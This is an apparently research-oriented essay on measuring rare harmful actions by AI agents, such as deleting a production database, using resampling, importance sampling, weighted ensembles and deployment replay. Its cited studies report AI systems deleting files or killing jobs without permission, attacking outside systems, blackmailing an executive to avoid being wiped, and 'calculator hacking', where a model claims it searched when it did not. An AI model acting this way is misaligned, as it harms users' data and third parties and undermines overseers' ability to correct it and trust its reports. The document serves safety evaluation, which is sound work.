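In this invented example, a stray token sampled at T = 1.5 garbles a path in the agent's copy command. The copy fails halfway, and the agent deletes the original database while cleaning up. The tester restores the environment to its state just after the failed command and runs the agent from there 200 times at deployment temperature. The agent deletes the database in 60 of those runs. The tester then does another 200 runs from just before the garbled command, and the agent deletes the database in none of them.

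| Result | What it shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 60 deletions in 200 after the command | The deployed policy deletes the database in about 24% to 37% of continuations from this point | How often the deployed policy reaches this point |
| No deletions in 200 from before the command | The deletion rate from here is probably below 1.5% | Whether the rate is one in a hundred or one in a trillion |
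| The difference between them | The garbled command and the error it caused greatly increased the risk | Whether the deployed policy would write such a command |

The difference is too large to be luck. If the true rate were 15% at both points, the chance of seeing no deletions in 200 continuations would be less than one in a trillion.

But the clean result is still consistent with a deletion rate of up to 1.5%, which would mean 15,000 deletions a day at a million tasks a day. Since the command leads to a deletion 30% of the time, the deployed policy could also be writing it in up to about 5% of tasks, which is too often to dismiss as noise.

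One can tell from the token scores. If the stray token has a probability of one in a billion at deployment temperature, this route leads to three deletions in ten billion tasks, or about one every nine years.

But other stray tokens might have done the same damage. The 100,000 invalid tokens have a combined probability of one in 10,000 at T = 1. If every one of them would have garbled the command as badly, the rate from that point becomes 3 in 100,000, or 30 deletions a day, and 200 continuations would have less than a 1% chance of including a deletion. The tester should try several other garbled versions of the command and check whether deployment truncation removes the tokens that produce them. If it removes them all, the deployed agent can't garble the command in this way.

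A deletion that needs six wrong choices in a row, each with a 10% chance, gives a different pattern. If the tester cuts before the last wrong choice, about 20 of 200 continuations end in a deletion. About 2 do if the cut comes before the fifth choice, and probably none if it comes before the fourth. The rate also drops here, but at ordinary tokens. The deployed agent does fail this way, at a rate of one in a million, and it would be wrong to dismiss the failure just because an early cut gave no deletions.

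The test has a similar weakness when a deletion depends on one very unlikely token in an ordinary situation. Sampling 200 continuations from any cut before that token will almost certainly produce no deletions, whether the token's probability is one in a million or one in a trillion. The token's log-probability distinguishes these cases, so a tester who can't obtain it loses the part of the test that matters most for the rarest actions.

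### Choosing the cuts and checking the replay

Running more continuations makes the estimated failure rate more precise, and the compute each one takes depends mostly on the turn from which it resumes. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), which resumes agents that repair computer networks, puts the standard error of an estimated rate at no more than 1 / (2√n) for n continuations. That is 25 percentage points for 4 continuations and 3.5 for 200. The researchers completed 618 continuations per GPU-hour when they resumed from late turns, but only 17.8 when they resumed from one of the first three, so it makes sense to start near the harmful action and work backwards. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the same backward search as a way of training agents. The search starts near the end of a successful run and moves back until the success rate drops, which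 indicates that it has passed a crucial step.

The closest published version of the full search measures failed tasks instead of harm. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted two coding agents from many points in their failed runs to see where the chance of success fell. They first ran 8 continuations from each of a set of evenly spaced points, then searched between neighbours whose success rates differed by at least 25 percentage points. They then raised the number of continuations on each side of the largest drop to 32. For the main agent, this took an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

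In 30 of that agent's 47 failed runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. In simulated repeats of the search, even the full procedure identified the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. A tester who moves the cut earlier may so find a gradual decline instead of a sudden drop, and shouldn't insist on blaming one token or command.

Reading the transcript is a poor substitute for this search. Shen and colleagues asked four AI judges to name the first mistake in each failed run, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. That step was usually unremarkable. In one run, the chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 after an ordinary file search turned the agent's attention to the wrong part of the program. A reader of a high-temperature rollout may likewise blame the garbled command because it looks strange, when an earlier, sensible-looking decision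 did more to cause the deletion.

The replay also has to restore the environment correctly. Shen and colleagues re-ran the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and rejected the run if any output differed, apart from harmless details such as times. Only 70 of 94 runs passed. They also checked, on five runs, that continuations from the beginning succeeded about as often as ordinary attempts. Someone testing the database agent could make the same comparison to check that restarting doesn't itself change how often the agent deletes things.

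A control is needed because an agent may act differently on a second try by chance. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether replacing one action in a failed run would make the agent succeed. They calculated the success rate after the replacement minus the rate after replaying the agent's original action. They had already limited their set to failures that recurred in at least two of three new attempts, but they still had to drop 16 of 78 because replaying the original action led to success more than 20% of the time. In the invented example, the control would be to replay the garbled command and compare the result with continuations in which the deployed policy writes its own command at that point.

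A harmful action may reflect a real failure of the deployed policy even if it recurs in only some continuations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test on internal coding sessions in which that model, or the older Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted files, killed jobs or done something else destructive without permission. Researchers cut each session just before the destructive action and sampled one new action. Fewer than half of the new actions were destructive, even though all the original ones were. A 30% recurrence rate after a high-temperature rollout would therefore not look unusually low.

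Good behaviour in a single run can also be due to chance. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic investigated a research model that had attacked outside systems during a test and then stopped when it recognised a real company. When researchers resumed the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the continuations.

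Harmful actions earlier in a transcript can also make later ones more likely. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 stopped its attack in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. If a high-temperature database agent has already deleted several tables, it may delete more partly because of the earlier deletions. The tester should therefore place at least one cut before the first harmful action, not just before the worst one.

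### Why the model's own continuations are better evidence than edited text

The tester could also edit the transcript, replacing the garbled command with a clean one or inserting a warning, and see whether the agent still deletes the database. However, the model may respond differently to text it would not have written itself.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated office. An AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant that afternoon. The assistant can accept the decision, argue against it or threaten to reveal the affair. The researchers collected 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, cut them at each sentence and ran 100 continuations from each cut. They used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 throughout.

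In this scenario and one about whistleblowing, they then inserted sentences that might discourage the harmful act, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some of the sentences came from outside the current chain of reasoning, either written by hand or taken from another model or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences at the insertion point and chose those with the intended meaning. The table shows how often each kind of insertion had no effect on the nearby reasoning and how often it changed the model's plan.

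| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail, no effect | Blackmail, plan changed | Whistleblowing, no effect | Whistleblowing, plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored outside sentences more than twice as often as resampled ones. But it often acknowledged a resampled sentence and then carried on as before, so the share of changed plans differed by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The contrast was clearer in the final decisions, where outside sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing relatively little, while some kinds of resampled sentence reduced them by up to 100%.

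Part of that advantage may come from selection. If a model can produce a sentence expressing doubt at some point, doubt already fits its reasoning there. But this selection makes resampling better for predicting deployment, since the deployed model will also express doubt mainly where it fits.

Inserted text also had a large effect on Anthropic's research model. When researchers began the model's next reasoning step with a neutral opening, the model stopped its attack in 14.0% of continuations instead of 5.5%. When the opening asserted that the environment was real, the model stopped every time. A tester who adds even a harmless-looking sentence may therefore be measuring that sentence's effect.

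For the database agent, it is better to cut before the garbled command and let the deployed policy write its own. The 60 deletions in 200 deserve some caution because the deployed policy would hardly ever write the garbled command. The policy may ignore the error, as the models often ignored outside sentences, or react to it more strongly than to its own ordinary mistakes.

Macar and colleagues also found that a model's stated reason may have little to do with what it does. Sentences about self-preservation, such as one saying the assistant's survival comes first, were easy to remove by resampling, and removing them hardly changed the final decision. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The researchers sometimes had to resample repeatedly because an idea they had removed from one sentence returned in a later one. A high-temperature agent that writes "the old copy is redundant"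 and then deletes it therefore doesn't establish that the deployed agent would delete it for that reason. The tester would have to check whether deletions become less common in continuations where that thought never appears.

These experiments support drawing continuations from the model itself. But they used particular prompts at ordinary temperatures, so they don't support any particular estimate of how often failures found at high temperature also occur under the deployed policy. Macar and colleagues describe the computation needed for so many continuations as the main limitation of their method.

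### Odd situations also arise in real use

One might object that it doesn't matter whether noise produced the situation, because the deployed agent can face much the same problem when a broken tool returns a garbled path or a user mistypes a database name. If it would then delete the database 30% of the time, the developer should want to know.

Such situations are common enough that the objection is worth taking seriously. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) collects 1,917 episodes in which an agent's code failed after it had already changed something, and checks a sample of them for harmful actions after the error. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, faults in the test environment put the agents in strange situations. A misconfiguration gave them internet access after they had been told they had none, and the research model's assigned target shut down partway through its task.

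But the 30% then measures robustness, meaning how the agent copes when something goes wrong. The deployed failure rate also depends on how often things go wrong in that way. If a tool returns a garbled path in one out of every 10,000 tasks in the company's logs, the expected rate is 3 deletions per 100,000 tasks. If it happens once in a billion tasks, the same 30% hardly matters. High-temperature sampling can't supply this frequency, because the added randomness is unrelated to how often tools fail or users make mistakes.

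The kind of corruption may differ as well. A high temperature puts stray tokens into the agent's own commands and reasoning, while a faulty tool is more likely to return a cut-off file, an old record or nothing at all. Once a high-temperature rollout has suggested a weakness, a better test is to keep the agent at deployment temperature and introduce realistic faults into what it reads. Like the simulated agent that walks along a cliff, the database agent may be safe until something disturbs it, and the developer needs to know how likely a disturbance is and what happens after one.

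### Behaviour that depends on a particular input

Even a careful version of this test can miss behaviour tied to a specific input, such as an old server with "test" in its name. If the chance of deletion on any other server is one in a trillion, T = 2 raises it to one in a million in the two-token example, so 10,000 trials on other servers have about a 1% chance of producing a single deletion. That deletion would not reveal that the word "test" triggers the behaviour.

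Sampling affects only the text the agent writes, not the user's instructions or the server's name, so no temperature can put the missing word where the agent would react to it. Rewinding doesn't help either, because every continuation keeps the original name.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a result with the same limitation. In a limited set of scenarios, outside testers found no case in which the model undermined AI safety research without being set up to do so. But according to the card, the model might still undermine such research extremely rarely, only when it is highly confident that nobody would detect it, or only after "some other trigger".

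## Can high-temperature samples give the failure rate at deployment temperature?

The rewind-and-resample test measures how often the deployed policy does harm from one point in one rollout, but developers usually want to know what share of all tasks end in a deletion at deployment temperature. High-temperature rollouts may contain more deletions than rollouts at deployment temperature. A tester who knows how much the temperature changed each rollout's probability can in principle correct for this, but the correction works well only for a single choice and badly for a long rollout.

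### Reading the probability without sampling

A tester who knows the situation and the token that begins the harmful act can compute that token's probability without sampling. They run the text up to that point through the network once, then apply the deployment temperature and truncation to the logits. For the two-token agent, this gives a probability of one in a million.

For a command of several tokens, the tester multiplies together the probability of each token given the ones before it. This still takes only one pass through the model. Jones and colleagues used this shortcut to measure how likely a model was to give one particular harmful answer. The result is only a lower bound on the risk, because an agent can usually do the same harm with a different command.

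The text before the decision may also vary from run to run. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, study this case in market research, with a language model playing a shopper who chooses between brands. They record the model's probabilities at the token that settles the choice and average them over many runs, instead of counting which brand it picks. They prove that both methods converge on the same answer and that averaging never has higher variance than counting. In their study of price changes, averaging needed about a twentieth of the computation. The proof assumes sampling at T = 1 from the full vocabulary, but the same argument works at other settings if the tester uses those settings both to generate the runs and to read the probabilities.

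For a rare action, the saving can be much larger than that or vanish. If the deletion has a probability of about one in a million in every run, a few readings of that probability are enough. If it has a probability of 1% in one run out of 10,000 and zero in the rest, the average is still one in a million, but the tester needs tens of thousands of runs to see the risky case a few times. And if the agent has already settled the choice in its written reasoning, the delete command has a probability close to 0 or 1, so reading the probability tells the tester almost nothing more than counting deletions would.

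### Reweighting high-temperature rollouts

When reading isn't enough, the tester can sample from a proposal distribution and correct for it. Write p(x) for the probability of a rollout x under the deployed policy and q(x) for its probability under the proposal, and let h(x) be 1 if the rollout does harm and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the sum of p(x) × h(x) over all rollouts. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged but turns it into an average over rollouts from the proposal:

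failure rate = average, over rollouts drawn from q, of (p(x) / q(x)) × h(x)

The ratio p(x) / q(x) is called the importance weight, and the method is called importance sampling. In the two-token example, T = 2 makes the deletion a thousand times more likely, so each deletion gets a weight of 0.001. A tester who samples 3,000 decisions at T = 2 and sees three deletions estimates the rate as 3 × 0.001 / 3,000, or one in a million. The estimate is as precise as a count of one-in-a-thousand events, so the tester needs only a thousandth of the samples required at the deployment temperature.

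The weight of a whole rollout is the product of the ratios for the tokens the agent wrote. The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel, because a given command is equally likely to produce a given result at either temperature. The same logits give each token's probability at both temperatures, so computing the weights requires no extra passes through the network.

The estimate is right on average only if the proposal gives some probability to every harmful rollout that the deployed policy can produce. Raising the temperature alone never reduces a probability to zero. But if the test truncates more tightly than the product does, the estimate misses every failure that needs a token the product keeps and the test removes. Truncation in the product doesn't bias the estimate, because a rollout that the deployed agent can't produce gets a weight of zero. The tester also needs the probability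 of every token, which outsiders can't get for the newest closed models. The judge must be reliable too, because one false alarm with a large weight can dominate the result.

### Why long rollouts defeat the weights

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off almost every time. Let D be the average of ln(p(x) / q(x)) over deployed rollouts, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the deployed policy p and the proposal q. A typical deployed rollout has a ratio of about e^D, so the proposal produces it about e^D times less often than the deployed policy does. The tester therefore needs roughly e^D samples from the proposal to learn as much as they would from one ordinary deployed rollout.

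The divergence adds up over the tokens of a rollout. Suppose it averages 0.02 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) per token.

| Tokens in the rollout | Total divergence | Proposal samples per ordinary rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 nats | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2 nats | 7 |
| 500 | 10 nats | 22,000 |
| 2,000 | 40 nats | 2 × 10^17 |

Raising the temperature makes the dangerous token more likely, which reduces the number of rollouts needed, but divergence on the earlier tokens increases it. In the 100,000-token example, a temperature of about 1.35 makes the dangerous token about 35 times more likely and gives a divergence of roughly 0.02 nats per token. If the agent writes 500 tokens before the choice, that divergence multiplies the rollouts needed by about 22,000. Importance sampling would then need several hundred times as many rollouts as running the agent at T = 1 and counting failures.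 These are order-of-magnitude estimates because the weights vary a good deal between rollouts.

The problem is easy to miss because the estimate usually looks reassuring. Nearly all sampled rollouts get weights close to zero, and very rarely one gets an enormous weight, so most estimates are too low, often exactly zero, and a few are far too high. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe similar collapses when estimating how often random inputs make a given token the model's top choice. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no such input and returned zero. They note that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate raises a false alarm or misdirects auditing effort. When the failure could be a deleted database, underestimating is normally the worse mistake.

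Testers can check the estimate by averaging the weights over all samples from the proposal, harmful or not. The average should be about 1, because the deployed policy's probabilities add up to 1. An average far below 1 means the samples have missed most of what the deployed agent does. Testers can also compute the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If one rollout in 10,000 carries nearly all the weight, the effective sample size is close to 1, and the tester effectively has a single observation. The estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong, because a proposal can cover ordinary rollouts well and miss the harmful ones.

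### Fitting a curve through several temperatures

A tester can try to estimate the failure rate without weighting samples, by measuring it at several raised temperatures and extrapolating down to the deployment temperature. For a single choice between two tokens, the odds rule makes this extrapolation exact. If the agent chooses deletion one time in a thousand at T = 2, squaring the odds gives a rate of about one in a million at T = 1.

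Squaring the failure rate at T = 2 does not reliably estimate the rate at T = 1 when the deletion depends on several choices. If the deletion requires six wrong choices in a row, each with a 10% chance at T = 1, the true rate is one in a million. At T = 2 each wrong choice has a 25% chance, so all six happen about once in 4,100 rollouts. Squaring that rate gives an estimate of one in 17 million.

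In a longer rollout, the curve can also change direction, as DeepSeek's rate of illegal trades did above T = 0.6. The 100,000-token example shows how large the extrapolation error can then be. The table gives the chance that the agent writes 500 valid tokens and then chooses the deletion.

| Temperature | Chance of an intact rollout that ends in deletion |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.5e-7 |
| 1.1 | 2.5e-6 |
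| 1.2 | 2.1e-6 |
| 1.3 | 6e-8 |

The rate falls more than thirtyfold between T = 1.2 and T = 1.3. A tester who extrapolated from only those two points down to T = 1 would predict a deletion in about one in 460 rollouts, more than 2,000 times the true rate. To choose the right curve, the tester would have to know how the rate behaves near the deployment temperature, which is what they were trying to find out.

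### Proposals that change less than temperature does

A high temperature is an inefficient proposal because it changes the distribution of every token, including the hundreds that have nothing to do with the harm. The ideal proposal would be the deployed policy restricted to its harmful rollouts. Every sample would be harmful and have a weight equal to the failure rate, so one sample would be enough to determine that rate. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, but other proposals can get closer to it than a high temperature does.

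Angell and colleagues built such a proposal to avoid drawing 10,000 ordinary samples per request. They first steer the model so that it refuses less often. To do this, they average the network's internal activity over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, treat the difference as the direction that produces refusals, and partly remove that direction while the model writes.

They then bring the steered model back towards the original in two ways. They can mix the two models' probabilities at each token, so that the proposal gives some probability to anything the original might write. They can also use the steered model for only the opening tokens and the original for the rest. Each token after the switch has a ratio of 1, so a longer answer doesn't add to the divergence. They choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switch point using a trial run on a tenth of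 the requests.

With 1,000 samples per request, estimates from this proposal generally agreed with rates from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. They also tested it on harmless but leading questions that might draw out flattery or invented facts. On these questions, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

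Ten thousand ordinary samples can't establish a rate much below one in 10,000, so their check can't confirm the method's much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10^-12 for Phi-4 on one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The comparison also leaves out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer.

The experiments cover single answers from models that don't reason before answering, and they require access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues give a formula for several turns, which multiplies the ratios from all the turns, but have not tested it. With several turns, the length problem would return unless the proposal altered only a few tokens in the whole conversation. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include every reasoning token, even if the judge evaluates only the final answer.

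Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) wrote *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* with agents in mind. One of their examples of an event whose probability a developer should know is an agent deleting a production database. Their proposal is a copy of the model with altered parameters, trained to make the rare event more likely while a penalty keeps it close to the original. The strength of the penalty is adjusted according to the effective sample size. Unlike the steering method, this training needs no examples of the event, which is an advantage when nobody has seen one.

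Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. In one family of events with probabilities below 10^-7, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation spent on training. They used two small models, GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. The result is good evidence that probabilities this small can be estimated for some events. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that works for hours, where the mismatch at each token has far longer to accumulate, as they warn.

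### Copying promising rollouts

Another approach leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and devotes more of the computation to rollouts that seem to be heading toward a dangerous action. Physicists developed it in the 1990s to simulate rare molecular events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies it to generated text.

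1. Start N answers and give each a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the unmodified model extend each answer to the next checkpoint.
3. Sort the partial answers into groups, using some signal of how likely each is to end in the rare event.
4. Give every group about the same number of places. Fill a group's places by drawing from its members in proportion to their weights, so that some get several copies and others disappear, and share the group's total weight equally among the copies.
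5. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those in which the event occurred.

Suppose a tester runs 100 copies of the database agent, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first checkpoint, 98 are preparing a backup and two are looking for files to remove. The tester resamples each group to 50 copies and splits the group's total weight equally among them. Each copy in the backup group now has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each copy in the other group has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the 50 copies in the second group go on to delete the database, and none in the first do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

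The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, because neither extending nor copying partial rollouts changes the expected total. Extending a partial rollout leaves its expected contribution the same because its chance of ending in harm is the average of the chances after each possible continuation. When the tester copies, a partial rollout with weight w in a group with total weight W and n places gets n × w/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so the expected total weight of the copies is still w. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any number of answers and any grouping that uses only the text written so far.

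Poor grouping doesn't bias the estimate but can make it very noisy. In one test, a small model wrote children's stories, and the rare event was a toxic story. For one prompt, its estimated probability was 1.24 × 10^-5, based on about a million ordinary samples. Liu and colleagues ran their method many times on this test, with 14,336 samples per run.

| How they grouped the partial stories | Average estimate | Spread between runs | Efficiency relative to ordinary sampling |
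|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.14e-5 | 7.00e-5 | 0.18 |
| By a toxicity score | 1.86e-5 | 4.79e-5 | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activity, then by the score | 1.29e-5 | 2.00e-5 | 2.16 |

The toxicity score alone did worse than ordinary sampling, probably because the first few words of a story rarely contain anything toxic, even if the ending will. The model's internal activity was more informative that early in the story. But even the best version only doubled the efficiency, and the spread between its runs was larger than the probability it was estimating. Its practical advantage is that it returned zero in only about 3% of runs, while ordinary sampling with the same budget would find no toxic story in about 84%.

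Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. Estimates from their combined grouping differed from the reference rate by 14% to 26% across three categories of harm, compared with 31% to 129% for the steering method. These events were fairly common, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. In the two most common categories, counting harmful answers among 1,024 ordinary samples would have been about as precise. The ranking is also uncertain because each method had only five runs.

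The combined grouping has its clearest advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event about seven times as common, and reused the old samples. The combined grouping's estimate stayed within about 2% of the reference, while the steering method's was off by 58% because it had concentrated its samples on the original event. A tester who first counts only deleted databases and later decides to count overwritten backups too would face the same situation.

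For an agent, the method should suit a deletion that requires six wrong choices in a row. If the tester can recognise rollouts that have made every wrong choice so far and keeps 1,000 copies of them at each stage, the standard error is about 23% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 19 million rollouts for the same precision. The method doesn't help when a deletion depends on a single unlikely token during a routine backup, because no earlier sign distinguishes the rollouts that will delete from those that won't. Reading the logits works best in that case. Copying an agent also means copying its files, databases and open connections at every checkpoint, which isn't necessary with stories.

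### From tested requests to untested ones

These methods estimate the failure rate for a fixed starting point, but users phrase the same request in many ways. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the tested model into complying. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often varied by several orders of magnitude across wordings. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.3 × 10^-7 with the original wording to 0.28 with the worst rewording.

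They confirmed the pattern with ordinary sampling. For a subset of 100 requests, they sampled 100 answers per request from Llama-3.1-8B. At least one answer was harmful for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. An exact failure rate for one wording of the database task could therefore be a poor guide to the rate across all the wordings users will type.

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of these rates from a small sample of requests. They first measure the probability p that each request produces the bad behaviour, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect the highest scores to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

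Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p for the worst request by a constant factor below 1, where p is the probability that the request produces the dangerous action. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a −ln p of 20, or a probability of 2 × 10^-9, and the worst of 1,000 has 16, or 1 × 10^-7. The factor is then 16/20 = 0.8. For the worst of 100,000 requests, the forecast is 16 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 10.2, a probability of about 4 × 10^-5. For the worst of a million, it is 10.2 × 0.8 = 8.2, a probability of about 3 × 10^-4.

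In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method.

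A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is a test that finds no failures. But the forecasts extrapolate to more requests, not to other temperatures. Probabilities measured at T = 1.5 would give a forecast for a product running at T = 1.5, so the tester still needs each request's probability at deployment temperature. The forecast also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, and because it relies on only ten points, chance can skew it. If the agent deletes databases only when a server has "test" in its name, and none of the tested servers does, the ten highest scores would give no sign that the probability jumps for such servers.

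### Using noisier agents to decide where to test

A tester can also use noisy rollouts only to find where the deployed agent might fail, then measure the failure rate by running the deployed agent itself. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), with agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. The finished agents rarely failed, but they had failed often earlier in training, when they were less skilled and some also acted with added noise.

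The researchers trained a small network on those earlier failures to predict how likely an agent was to fail from its starting conditions, which were the shape of the track or the pose of the body. To find a failure of the finished agent, they generated thousands of possible starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. To estimate the failure rate, they sampled starts in proportion to the square root of the predicted risk and corrected with importance weights. The table gives the number of episodes each approach needed. The search figures are medians over five agents.

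| Task | Random starts | Guided starts |
|---|---|---|
| Find one fall, standing body | 110,000 | 33 |
| Find one crash, car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of 3, standing body | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of 3, car | 11,000 | 750 |

Finding a fall therefore took thousands of times less effort, while estimating how often falls happen took 34 times less. The gain was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion, whereas a search can stop at the first failure.

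The weights in this method apply only to the starting conditions. The finished agent chooses all its own actions, so each episode's weight is a single ratio instead of a product over hundreds of steps. For the database agent, evaluators would run many different migrations at a high temperature, learn which kinds tend to end in deletion, and then run those kinds at deployment temperature. Incoherent rollouts would waste some effort, but they couldn't count as failures in the final estimate.

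The method assumes that the noisy agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a case where the chance of failure is the difficulty of the starting condition multiplied by the weakness of the agent. The predictor can then misjudge how weak the finished agent is and still guide the search, because only the relative difficulty of the starting conditions matters. If the finished agent fails for entirely different reasons, the predictor directs the search to the wrong starting conditions.

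This assumption is more doubtful for language-model agents at high temperature. If their failures come mostly from stray tokens, the predictor may learn only that long tasks fail more often than short ones, which is little help in predicting where the deployed agent will misjudge a situation. Repeating the exact tasks that failed isn't reliable either. Uesato and colleagues reran the starting positions that had caused failures in training, and one agent trained to stand had learned to handle all of them but still fell from others. As a precaution, they suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

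### Comparing predicted rates with observed ones

A laboratory estimate is most convincing when someone later compares it with results from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues made this comparison for several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind became the forecast. After release, the same grader counted misbehaviour in the new model's real conversations.

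Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many.

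The high correlation somewhat overstates how well the method predicts rates, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall. The simulation was more useful in the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half, and was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of them.

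Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the replay and the real product, and they suspect the main cause was a different sampling pipeline. If the replay had matched production perfectly, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. If an unintended difference in how a company samples from its own model can contribute to a 21-fold error, a tester who deliberately raises the temperature needs strong evidence before quoting a failure rate for the deployed agent.

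Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. When this model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only services, a GPT-5.4 judge could not reliably tell simulated sessions from real ones. It picked the simulated session as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the model lacked that access.

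The forecasts concern behaviour that occurs at least about once in 100,000 replies, so none of this checks a one-in-a-million failure. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, as Uesato and colleagues did with starting conditions. Even that would miss a failure that depends on a new ability the model had no reason to use in earlier conversations.

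## Which other ways of sampling reach rare actions with less incoherence?

Using a high temperature throughout a rollout garbles the text that leads up to a dangerous choice. In the 100,000-token example, with 500 tokens before the choice, this limits the gain to about threefold. A tester can reduce the garbling by raising the temperature on fewer tokens, or by shifting the probabilities towards something other than a uniform distribution.

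### Heating only the opening

A tester can sample the opening tokens at a high temperature and the rest at deployment temperature. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues used a decaying temperature to extract passages of training data that a language model had memorised. The method suits memorised text because the high temperature only has to produce an unusual opening, after which the model can reproduce the passage at a lower temperature.

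Suppose the tester samples the first 20 tokens of the example at T = 1.5 and the other 480 at T = 1. About 14% of rollouts then reach the choice without an invalid token, compared with practically none when all 500 are sampled at T = 1.5. The importance weights also stay manageable, because only the tokens sampled at the higher temperature add to the divergence. The divergence is about 1.9 nats for 20 such tokens and 47 nats for 500, so the tester needs roughly seven samples per ordinary rollout instead of an impractically large number.

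The drawback is that the deployed policy makes every later choice, including whether to delete. Sampling the opening at high temperature raises the deletion rate only if some openings lead to deletion more often than others. Suppose the agent begins by announcing that it will clear out the old copy in one task out of 10,000, and then deletes the database 1% of the time. If the higher temperature makes that announcement 100 times as common, deletions by this route rise from one in a million to one in 10,000. But if the deletion depends on one unlikely token during a routine backup, and is equally likely after every opening, the higher temperature does not raise the deletion rate.

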